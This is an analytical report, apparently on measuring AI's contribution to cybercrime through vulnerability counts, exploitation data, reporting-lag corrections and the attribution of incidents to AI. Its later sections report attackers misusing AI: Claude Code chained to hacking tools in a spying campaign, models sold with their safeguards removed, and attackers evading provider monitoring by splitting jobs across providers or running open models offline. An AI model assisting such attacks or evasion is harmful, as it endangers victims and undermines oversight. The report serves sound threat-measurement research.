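Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* tests the inference more carefully. It fits growth curves to the monthly counts of the 100 organizations that issue the most CVEs and looks for a point at which each one's growth rate changed. Only 24 had measurably accelerated in the previous 18 months. Across all issuers, growth had already sped up in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so some of the increase since then would probably have happened anyway. However, an issuer whose staff are already processing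 as many reports as they can will show no acceleration, even if AI greatly increases the number of valid reports it receives.

By November, the year's total was about 52,000 higher than the total for 2025, and cataloguing could no longer explain most of the growth. Adding Gamblin's projections to the entries already published gives about 16,000 from GitHub and VulnCheck for the full year. Even if all of these were old flaws with new numbers, they would account for less than a third of the increase. Bressers's view is therefore plausible, but the rest of the increase also includes growth in the amount of software and in the number of people looking for flaws. A majority of the growth would be at least 26,000 flaws, about 60 times the number credited to Anthropic, so the claim rests almost entirely on inference.

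### The spike at 21 organisations

At the 21 organisations that Epoch AI studied, serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The May figure was likely to rise, because some flaws enter the public record long after someone finds them.

The spike does not measure the model's skill alone, because Anthropic also gave participants free usage. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on searching and finds 10 serious flaws. It then gets a new model with free credits, uses $1 million worth of them and finds 36. Its count has risen by 260%, but each flaw now costs about $28,000 to find instead of $10,000. The count alone is not enough to tell whether the old model would have found just as many with the same budget, or far fewer because the easy flaws go first and the later ones cost more to find.

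OpenAI's Daybreak, a programme like Glasswing, also added to the spending. All 21 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so there was no comparison group of similar companies without it.

A proper test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget. The closest example so far comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl. After hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. This suggests earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos could find, at least in one of the world's most heavily examined programs. The start-up AISLE reports that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, but recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it unaided in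 a large program.

Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves people time. Curl's later experience counts against this. Anthropic has offered open-source projects an automatic scanner since October, and according to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports. Six were minor flaws, and nine were awaiting a decision. Many of the scanner's reports go unchecked to maintainers who asked to receive them that way, so this is not quite a fair test of the model.

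### Counting exploited flaws

The important measure for misuse forecasts is how many flaws attackers use, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that this number is rising. It counts 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The monthly average rose 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6, which is much too large a rise to be chance.

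Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts Google's increase at almost 100%. Both percentages can be right if Google had counted about 71 exploited flaws by the end of August 2025 and the rest later that year.

Google's figures for 2026 will probably rise. In its review of attacks in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its numbers change as past incidents come to light. There has been more time to add such incidents to the 2025 count, so comparing the two years may understate the growth.

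Google reports that most of the increase came from flaws that already had a patch. Its researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch fixed, and attack people who have not installed it. The count doesn't show which attackers used AI, but it fits the NCSC's prediction that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws.

In one of Google's examples, an autonomous AI research agent, Hacktron AI, found a flaw in BeyondTrust software to help the company. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Like the MOVEit flaw, it counts as one exploited flaw regardless of how many groups used it.

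VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is much longer than Google's and grew more slowly in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck added 495 flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. The added flaws were equal to 1.4% of new CVEs, down from 2.7% in late 2023, though VulnCheck has since described that share as stable.

Even a stable share would not be reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws would still grow with the number disclosed. For example, 1.4% of 100,000 is twice 1.4% of 50,000. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's list had gained 1,363 entries in 2026 by mid-November. If VulnCheck counted these the same way as the 495 from the first half of the year, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, and the monthly rate more than doubled, from about 83 to about 194. That would be stronger evidence of rising exploitation than anything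 in the first-half report, which concluded that the danger from AI had been overhyped.

Another tracker shows no such jump. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 high-impact flaws for that month, 14% fewer than in July, even though disclosures were at a record high. But the company's analysts choose which flaws to include, so their list may miss growth in attacks on less important software.

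Lists of exploited flaws also grow when recording improves, because a flaw cannot appear in a list of exploited CVEs until it has a CVE identifier. Tools for running websites, especially WordPress add-ons, made up a third of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies that began issuing many more CVEs for those add-ons. VulnCheck itself had issued the identifiers for 34 of the 495 flaws, which is not far short of the roughly 45 extra flaws that make up the 10% rise.

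### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run commands remotely on someone else's computer. This may be partly because researchers have good reason to point their agents first at software exposed to the internet.

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery was attributed to AI, or 1.3%. It concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to attract attackers, because 1.3% is close to the 1.4% rate for all flaws.

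The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of the AI-found flaws that attackers have exploited so far. The 1.4% is the number of flaws first seen exploited in the first half of 2026 divided by the number of CVEs published in that half, and 148 of those 495 exploited flaws were more than a year old. A fairer comparison would use other flaws of the same age. Of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, about 200 (0.6%) had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication. This comparison is also inexact, because some of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than a month, but it gives little support to the idea that AI-found flaws are as safe as others.

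With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The Anthropic figure is even less certain, because only two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%, were exploited. VulnCheck treats that rate as a sign that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated, but a true rate of 1.3% could produce the same result by chance.

### Why the delay seems to be shrinking

VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This appears to match the NCSC's prediction that AI would shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation.

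Some of the fall could come from measuring too early. Suppose a flaw is published in June 2026 and attackers first use it in December. Data collected in July would leave it out but include June flaws that attackers used within a week. This effect, which statisticians call censoring, makes the delays for recent flaws look short.

VulnCheck's median includes older flaws too, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws published each half-year, 40 after a week and 60 after a year. Each half-year's list of newly exploited flaws then has 40 quick cases and 60 slow ones, so the median delay is a year. If the number of published flaws doubles, the next list has 80 quick cases but still only 60 slow ones, because the slow ones come from the smaller group published a year earlier. The median drops from a year to a week, although attackers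 have not become faster.

Backfilling, or assigning CVEs to old flaws, can also shorten the recorded delay between disclosure and exploitation. If GitHub assigns a CVE to a flaw that has been public since 2023 and attackers exploit the flaw a month later, the recorded delay is one month instead of three years.

Other figures in the same report suggest that attackers did not speed up at every stage. The share of exploited flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. This agrees with Google's finding that the growth came from flaws that were already public.

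The simplest remedy is to count only exploitation that occurs within a fixed period after each flaw is published. VulnCheck counted how many CVEs had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication and found roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of quickly exploited flaws had hardly changed, even though many more flaws were published. By the end of January 2027, every flaw published in the second half of 2026 will have been public for 31 days. If the jump in VulnCheck's list since July is real and attackers have become faster, the 31-day count for that half should be well above 200.

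## Allowing for late adoption and late reporting

Most loss records take much longer to become complete than VulnCheck's 31-day count, so a misuse forecast can look wrong simply because someone checked it too early.

There are three delays between a new AI capability and a published loss. The first is the adoption lag, the time criminals take to start using the capability. Victims then take time to notice an attack, and record-keepers take time to publish it. These two delays together make up the reporting lag. Statisticians can estimate how many past incidents are still missing from a record because of the reporting lag, but those estimates don't cover crimes that haven't happened yet because of the adoption lag.

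### From attack to published figure

| Record | Attack to discovery | Discovery to published data |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts from blockchains | Minutes to hours | Hours for the news, months for half-yearly reports |
| Break-ins to company networks | Two weeks at the median, four months for spying, over a year in some cases | Over a year for some cases in annual reports |
| Data breaches | Rarely published separately | At least 80% within a year of the breach, 90% within 18 months |
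| Long-running deceptions | About four months in the one case with a good estimate | At least 11 months for a January complaint in the FBI's annual report |

On 18 November 2026 attackers took only minutes to empty a $3.43 million vault run by K3 Capital. The company paused the vault 40 minutes after the first transactions, according to White, who tracks such thefts on the website *Web3 Is Going Just Great*. The public usually learns of a hack within a day. Global Ledger's *$187.75B in high-risk exposure across 99 crypto exchanges* puts the average time from a hack to its disclosure at 17.7 hours in the first half of 2026, down from 37.2 hours a year earlier.

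Intruders in company networks can stay hidden much longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For spies the median was 122 days, and users of a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant published these figures on 23 March 2026 (CSO Online, *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape*, 2026), so a case from January 2025 took more than a year to reach the public.

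The median delay was also 122 days for North Koreans who got IT jobs under false pretences. This is the closest we have to a measured delay for a long-running deception. Investment scams may take longer to come to light. Most of the victims the FBI contacted in 2025 still did not know about the fraud, so their delay had no end date.

The FBI's yearly totals don't show this delay, because the FBI counts complaints in the year it receives them. If someone loses money in 2024 but discovers and reports it in 2025, the loss is counted in 2025. The totals therefore never look incomplete, but they put some losses in the wrong year. CVE counts have the same problem, because Gamblin and others date each flaw by when it entered the catalogue.

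### How first figures change

On 21 November 2026 a thief robbed Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies between blockchains. Blockchain researchers first estimated the loss at about $4.9 million, but Chainflip later put it at around $12 million in a message to the thief. In April, Hyperbridge, which links blockchains, raised its reported loss about tenfold within three days, from $237,000 to about $2.5 million, according to BeInCrypto's *Hyperbridge Confirms Bridged Polkadot Exploit Was 10x Worse Than First Reported*. The first figure covered only the sale of forged tokens, while the new one included related losses across four blockchains.

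These revisions make little difference to a monthly series. The extra $7.1 million from Chainflip is less than 3% of CertiK's gross total for November, and it doesn't change a count of thefts above $10,000. The cause of a theft can be harder to establish than its size. The Chainflip thief's transaction carried the service's own digital signature, which suggests a stolen key. Chainflip says it knows how the key was exposed but has not published its findings, so it is too early to say whether the theft should be counted in a series on code flaws.

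Some breaches enter the data months after they happen. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) uses American records that give the date of each breach and the date it was reported. The records contained 5 breaches from January 2022 at the end of that month, and 91 by the end of the year.

Late reports can also reverse a trend. At the end of 2022, the records showed 74 breaches for October and 71 for November, a fall of 4%. (These counts are the paper's dollar totals divided by the $4.35 million it assumes for each breach.) Once a full year of reports had come in for each month, the counts were 129 and 146, a rise of 13%. However, the paper gives a total of 859 breaches for 2018 to 2023, while its monthly figures for 2022 alone add up to about 1,680, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

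Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found a similar reversal in notices that companies must send to state attorneys general. The number of breaches appeared to fall after 2020, but the trend turned upward once the researchers added an estimate of breaches not yet reported.

Figures can also fall as records fill up, as CertiK's count of third-quarter thefts did.

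### The reporting triangle

Insurers have long had to set money aside for accidents that have happened but nobody has claimed for yet. They estimate these unreported claims with a reporting triangle, a table with a row for each month in which incidents occurred and a column for each length of reporting delay. Epidemiologists use the same table to estimate current cases of a disease, and *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* adapts a method that insurers developed.

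The triangle below uses invented numbers and shows what an analyst would know on 30 June. Each cell gives the running total of incidents reported by that point.

| Month of incident | Same month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 42 | 70 | 91 | 100 |
| February | 38 | 69 | 88 | 100 |
| March | 40 | 71 | 91 | 100 |
| April | 44 | 77 | 99 | ? |
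| May | 50 | 84 | ? | ? |
| June | 52 | ? | ? | ? |

Suppose every report arrives within three months. The latest totals for January to June are then 100, 100, 100, 99, 84 and 52. June's total is about half of March's, but reports of June incidents have had only one month to arrive. January's total after one month was 42, which is lower than June's.

The first three months are complete, so they show how quickly reports usually arrive. Of their 300 incidents, 120 (40%) were in the records by the end of the same month, 210 (70%) a month later and 270 (90%) a month after that. These percentages are the completion factors. To correct a recent month, divide by the factor for its age:

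estimated final count = count so far ÷ share normally reported by that age

For June, that is 52 ÷ 0.40 = 130.

| Month | Reported so far | Completion factor | Estimated final count | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 99 | 90% | 110 | 102 to 118 |
| May | 84 | 70% | 120 | 103 to 137 |
| June | 52 | 40% | 130 | 97 to 163 |

The apparent fall has become a rise of 30%. The range for June is wide because more than half of its estimated incidents are still missing. A rough standard error is:

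standard error = estimate × √((1 − share) × (1/a + 1/b))

Here *a* is the number of incidents reported so far, and *b* is the number the complete months had at the same age. For June the standard error is 130 × √(0.6 × (1/52 + 1/120)), or about 17, and the 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way. The apparent halving is therefore almost certainly not real, but the June figure alone does not prove a rise.

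This formula assumes that reports are independent, but often they are not. When a payroll company is hacked, hundreds of its clients may send notices in the same week. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the range from past errors. They rerun the method using only the data available on earlier dates and measure how far the estimates were from the final counts. They also use the incomplete months to estimate the completion factors, which in the example would lower the June estimate only from 130 to 129.

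The approach can work well on real breaches. Using a more elaborate model, Xu and colleagues estimated 139 breaches for October 2022 and 155 for November. The estimates were 6% to 8% too high, but they correctly showed a rise between the two months, while the raw counts showed a fall.

This correction works less well for dollar totals. The estimate of Chainflip's loss grew 2.4-fold after it was first made and Hyperbridge's grew more than tenfold, so an average of the two would be a poor guide to how much the estimate for the next theft will grow. A single large theft reported late can also exceed all the losses already recorded. It is safer to correct only the number of incidents and publish the dollar total with a warning that it is provisional.

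A triangle requires either two dates for every incident or copies of the data saved at regular intervals. Many trackers overwrite their old figures, so a forecaster should start saving monthly copies well before the forecast period begins.

### When the correction fails

Completion factors work only if reports keep arriving at the same speed. In the eight states that Avanzi and colleagues studied, the share of breaches reported in the quarter they happened fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. Applying the 2017 factor to early reports from 2021 would have given less than half the true number of breaches.

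A new reporting law can cause the opposite error. Since September 2019, Maine has required companies to report a breach within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a law like this raises the share of incidents reported in the same month from 40% to 60% in the invented triangle. If July has 100 incidents, 60 are reported by the end of the month, and dividing by the old 40% gives an estimate of 150. The estimate shows a 50% rise even though only the speed of reporting changed. By October all 100 reports are in and the error is gone. This is a good reason to use corrected figures for interim updates and to judge the forecast once the record is nearly complete.

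Waiting does not help if more victims report because the complaint form has become simpler. The triangle would correctly predict the extra complaints, but they would not be evidence of more crime.

A wave of publicity is easier to spot, because it brings in complaints about old and new incidents at once. Reports that arrive in the same month lie along a diagonal of the triangle, so a sudden rise along one diagonal suggests a change in reporting rather than in crime. Avanzi and colleagues found such swings in Indiana, where notices of small breaches were 24% below the expected number in one quarter and 31% above it in the next.

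AI may change how quickly victims notice attacks. If defenders use it to find intruders sooner, early counts will rise and the correction for late reporting will exaggerate the increase. Early counts will fall if attackers use it to hide better, making the corrected figures too low just when the problem is getting worse. Both could happen at once. Kutscher reports that companies found the first sign of an attack themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43%, yet the median time intruders stayed hidden also rose.

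More flexible models let the delay change over time. Xu and colleagues' model had an average error of 2.3 breaches, compared with 14.4 for the basic insurance method. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, also allowed delays to change, but their corrections still had errors when checked against the counts a year later. Those made at the end of 2017 were too low for the most recent months, while those made at the end of 2018 were mostly too high. Their data include some incidents that took five to ten years to surface, and no model fitted to a few years of reports can estimate delays that long with much accuracy.

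### How quickly criminals take up AI

A completion factor cannot correct for adoption lag, because it adjusts only for crimes that have happened but have not yet been reported. If a gang will start using AI next spring, it has no AI-assisted crimes missing from this year's records. The delay has to be estimated from evidence of what criminals are doing.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments on Dread, a large dark-web forum, for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". In Dread's hacking community, mentions rose from 0.2 per month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 19 per month afterwards. The terms first appeared in the bank fraud community 18 months after the release, and in the money laundering community after 27 months.

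These two delays are weaker evidence than they look. The bank-fraud community had only three AI mentions. If three mentions fell at random over the 35 months after the release, the first would come that late about one time in nine. The laundering community had five, all comments, and some may belong to the same conversation. A fraudster who writes emails with ChatGPT also has no particular reason to announce it. Still, the figures suggest that hackers started talking about AI long before people who move stolen money did.

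*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt AI partly because their old tools work and criminal start-ups have no outside investors to pay for experiments. Its researchers read about 3,200 threads from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. They found AI mostly in businesses that already depended on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Beginners preferred ready-made attack scripts to code they had to work to get from a chatbot. The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run servers, manage hijacked computers or cash out. But these forums mostly serve small-time offenders, so a professional gang could have adopted AI without leaving any trace there.

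By July 2026 some of the obstacles were getting smaller. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets were selling AI hacking services and models with their safeguards removed. One person used AI agents to carry out most of a ransomware attack called JadePuffer, including the negotiation with the victim. Another lone hacker spent 72 hours on an attack on cloud systems that would normally take weeks.

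These cases show that criminals are using AI, but not that they profit from it. In the JadePuffer attack, the AI may have made up the bitcoin address, in which case a ransom sent there would never reach the attacker. The attacker also failed to encrypt the victim's data in a way that would allow recovery. The accounts come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in the threat. Advertisements for criminal AI are also weak evidence, since *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found plenty of them but very little discussion of whether the products were useful.

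In the Axios article, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take expertise and expensive computers to run. When many criminals adopt AI may therefore depend less on when a strong open model comes out than on when someone rents it to them as an easy service, or when they find a way around the safeguards on a mainstream model.

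### Putting a limit on "not yet"

When recorded losses have not risen as forecast, a forecaster can often reasonably say that the rise is still to come, but only if they give a date by which it should appear. Frequent model releases make it tempting to omit the date, since the forecaster can always say that the last model was not quite good enough and start the waiting period again with the next one.

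A forecaster can avoid this by setting a deadline and spreading the prediction over the time before it. Without a deadline, they could remain equally confident forever. Suppose someone is 70% confident that AI will cause an unmistakable surge in thefts within two years, and thinks it equally likely to begin in any of the four half-years. Their confidence should fall to 64% after one half-year without a surge, 54% after two and 37% after three. After four, the forecast has failed.

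The clock should start at a dated event that others can check, such as the public release of the first model to reach a named score on a named test. The waiting period is then the sum of the delays:

waiting period = time until criminals can get the capability + adoption lag + reporting lag

A forecast might start when a company demonstrates a capability in a closed model. AISI found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so a cautious forecaster would allow seven months for them to catch up. Adoption adds another 18 months, a shaky estimate but one measured in the bank-fraud community on Dread. Thefts from blockchains are reported within days or weeks, so the forecast could first be tested on them after a little over two years. For data breaches, waiting for about 90% of the reports adds another 18 months, making 43 months in all. The original model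 will be long out of date by then, so forecasts about fast-moving capabilities are best tested on records that fill up quickly.

The forecaster should publish each part of this sum in advance, along with any circumstances that would justify an extension. One extension of six months might be fair if, for example, the expected open-weight model came out late. Sceptics have to respect the same date. If both sides agreed to wait two years, a sceptic who declares the danger over after six months has also changed the terms of the test.

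## Deciding whether AI was involved in an incident

Even if thefts surge before a forecast's deadline, the forecaster still has to show that AI was involved. Most tallies of AI crime record involvement only as yes or no, so they count a gang that used a chatbot to translate its ransom note the same way as a beginner who could not have broken in without an AI agent.

### Four grades of involvement

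| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| No sign of AI | A thief uses a password that an employee left in a public file |
| AI used somewhere | A gang has a chatbot translate its ransom note |
| AI saved time | A skilled hacker gets an AI model to write a script in ten minutes instead of a day |
| AI made the attack possible | Someone who cannot program has an AI agent break into a company |

Anyone who records "no sign of AI" should also record whether investigators looked for it, because a search that finds nothing is more informative than no search.

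A ransom note translated by AI adds nothing to the harm if the victim would have paid anyway. AI gives an attacker uplift only if it saves them time or makes the attack possible. To decide whether it did either, someone has to judge what the attacker would have done without AI.

When AI saves criminals time, its effect is especially hard to judge from individual incidents. Suppose a gang needs ten days for each theft and commits three a month. AI cuts the work to five days, and the gang now commits six. An investigator could study each of the six and correctly conclude that the gang was capable of it without AI. Yet three of them would not have happened without AI, and nobody can say which three. If the gang instead continues to commit three thefts a month, there is no uplift.

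Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by grading types of attack rather than single cases. They think AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025. They judge its contribution to the theft of data and passwords to be limited and secondary to other causes, but add that some of the attackers would probably not have acted without it. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) describes most AI-enabled activity as adding to attackers' existing methods rather than replacing them, so AI seems mostly to save them time.

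### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers' usage logs | What the attacker asked for and what the model did | Models that attackers run themselves, and often whether the attack worked |
| Forensic traces | Malware that contacts a model, or an AI agent's leftover files | Work done before the attack, and traces the attacker erased or faked |
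| Statements by attackers and courts | How and why the attacker used AI | Attackers nobody catches, and the truth when attackers boast |
| Victims' reports | What the victim saw or heard | Everything out of the victim's sight |
| Patterns across incidents | A change in targets, speed or method | Which cases involved AI, and whether AI caused the change |

This order ranks evidence that an attacker used AI. Logs are much weaker evidence of harm, because the provider may never learn what happened to the victim. The strongest cases combine sources. For example, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Google compares the usage logs of its Gemini models with malware from real incidents.

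Even without the AI provider's help, investigators occasionally see how an attacker used a model. The security company Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and permissions the attacker had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most investigations uncover far less evidence. A firm that has lost its files wants to recover them, and may not pay anyone to find out who or what wrote the malware.

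Victims know less still, and their reports may contain only a suspicion, like many of the complaints with the FBI's AI label.

The biggest gap in the logs is the use of open-weight models. An attacker who downloads one can use it offline, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and no company sees the requests. Attackers can also split a job between several providers so that none of them sees all of it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave monitored services if open models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards get too strict, or if most attacks do not need the best models.

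Confirmed cases could fall even as AI-assisted attacks rise, if a smaller share of those attacks use monitored models. Suppose AI-assisted attacks rise from 1,000 a year to 1,500, while the share that use monitored models falls from 80% to 40%. If providers catch half of the attacks they can see, confirmed cases fall from 400 to 300.

Bengio and colleagues warn that incident reports and security companies' research "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a trend may come from AI or from something unrelated. A rise in recorded attacks, for instance, could be due to better detection.

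### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on Anthropic's logs and is one of the most detailed public records of attackers using AI. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Preparation generally happens on the attacker's own machines, which the victim's investigators cannot examine, so even skilled forensic work probably misses most AI use.

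Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier.

Better detection could produce the same rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts misuse Claude in each half-year. At first Anthropic catches 20% of each group, or 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so higher-risk accounts are 33% of the accounts caught. Then it improves and catches 50% of the higher-risk group. It now catches 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk share rises to 56%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

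Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They also point to a shift in what the accounts did, with more searching for user accounts inside networks (up 8.9%) and less phishing (down 8.6%). This shift is reasonable evidence, but a team that had learnt to recognise live break-ins would also find more of the techniques used in them.

Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily. Their data also leaves out anyone who used another company's model, ran an open one or went undetected. One of their main findings is that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the figures they give for it are shares of this selected group, which can rise even if the number of attackers falls.

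The scores also don't measure losses. Guru and colleagues add the components together instead of multiplying them, so that working malware still gets a score when they know of no victim. They say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. This approach makes sense for a company deciding which users to worry about first, but the 832 accounts can't be used to estimate losses in dollars. The accounts are good evidence that attackers used AI and fair evidence that it saved many of them time.

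The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 comes closest to the top grade. It received the maximum score of 100, although several low-risk accounts used at least as many techniques as its 30. It differed from them because the attackers had connected Claude Code to hacking tools so that it could carry out one stage after another by itself. This was visible in the logs but would not have been in a list of techniques.

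### Thefts from old code

Without logs or forensic traces, analysts look for patterns that AI would probably leave. Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, told Cointelegraph that it can be difficult to prove a thief used AI to find a flaw, so she watches for changes in behaviour, such as a rise in thefts from old smart contracts. CertiK recorded 73 thefts from code that had been in use for at least a year in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025.

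AI could plausibly explain a rise in thefts from old smart contracts, because an AI agent can read thousands of contracts cheaply, while searching old code by hand is slow and usually not worth the effort. But the number of old contracts also grows every month, which would lead to more thefts even if thieves worked exactly as before.

In 2025 there were 22.5 such thefts per half-year on average, so 73 is more than three times the earlier rate. Growth in the number of contracts at least a year old could explain the whole increase only if that number had more than tripled between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026. People would have had to deploy over twice as many contracts between July 2024 and April 2025 as in all the years before. A surge in throwaway tokens might have raised the total that much, but it could hardly have done so for the number of contracts with money in them.

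Growth in the stock could still explain part of the rise, as could whatever is increasing thefts from newer code. CertiK counted 114 code-flaw thefts in total in the first half of 2025, according to Batycka's *Crypto lost to hacks and scams in H1 2025 tops 2024 total*, compared with 204 a year later. If the second half of 2025 was similar, thefts from newer code rose by about 43%.

| Assumption | Thefts from old code expected in the first half of 2026 |
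|---|---|
| Nothing changed since 2025 | 22 or 23 |
| The stock of old contracts doubles every year | 38 |
| The stock doubles every year, and thefts per contract rise by 43% | 54 |
| Recorded by CertiK | 73 |

Chance could easily produce the remaining gap of 19 with counts this small. The calculation deliberately favors the rival explanation by assuming that the stock doubles every year, which nobody has shown. It also removes any effect AI had on old and new code alike. Even so, it reduces a tripling to a modest excess.

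The evidence for a shift towards old code looks stronger than the evidence for the size of the rise. Old contracts accounted for 36% of code-flaw thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 20% the year before on the same assumption about late 2025. The share would have been unchanged only if CertiK had recorded 12 code-flaw thefts in the second half of 2025.

Thieves may be targeting old contracts because nobody is guarding them. Hacken explains that when a project moves to a new version, the old contracts often stay on the blockchain with customers' money still in them, while audits, monitoring and rewards for reporting bugs cover only the new one. The trading service Raydium had blocked deposits to its old contracts on its website, but anyone could still reach them directly, and a thief took $1.34 million. A better test would count thefts per thousand old contracts that hold, say, more than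 $10,000, and compare maintained contracts with abandoned ones.

Thefts from contracts without public source code are another possible sign that AI was involved. Developers sometimes publish only the machine-readable version of a contract, which is very hard for people to read. Tools can turn it back into something like source code, which language models can then search for mistakes. Chainalysis linked $36.7 million in thefts to such contracts.

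The $36.7 million in thefts is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports that the thefts hit five projects and that one of them, Truebit, lost $26.2 million, or 71% of the total. Without a comparable figure for earlier years, the total also cannot show a rise in losses.

Twelve days before stealing from Truebit, the thief took 5 ether from another project, Sparkle. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* quotes Chainalysis's conclusion that the thief was searching methodically and working up from small targets. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn considers Truebit a likely case of AI use, partly because its code was so old, but DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* notes that nobody has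 confirmed it. A patient person with a good decompiler could also have carried out the theft without AI.

Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that trying an identical attack on many contracts at once is consistent with "scripted or agent-driven" searching. Attackers used scripts long before they had AI agents, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that AI was involved.

### Labels made from news stories

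The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* covers more than $600 million in thefts, including those from Kelp DAO and Drift, and describes AI as enabling large-scale attacks. Its *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* attributes over $1.1 billion in losses in a year to AI-powered tools.

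An AI system wrote the explanations for both labels, basing them on a news article's statements about AI. The $1.1 billion entry cites warnings to leave DeFi as a sign of how severe the harm was. Neither explanation identifies which thefts involved AI or gives evidence of its use. The OECD states that the monitor's entries are not its official views, but someone who downloads the labels may never see that disclaimer.

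Hacken examined individual cases and came to a very different conclusion about the second quarter of 2026. It traced 88.3% of the $764 million stolen to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. At Drift, attackers spent about six months deceiving people at the project to obtain pre-signed transaction approvals, then emptied its vaults in roughly twelve minutes. At Kelp DAO, attackers fed false data to the only system that checked transfers between blockchains. Hacken found no forensically confirmed use of AI in any theft from a smart contract or protocol that quarter.

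This doesn't prove the OECD's entries wrong, since the people who deceived Drift's team may well have used AI to write messages or invent identities. But that possibility is a poor basis for attributing $600 million to AI.

A third entry, the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), describes how the exchange used AI to protect customers. It labels this an "AI Incident" on the grounds that the AI helped prevent harm from fraudsters who also used AI. Anyone adding up losses from the monitor's incidents could mistakenly include the $10.53 billion that Binance says it blocked.

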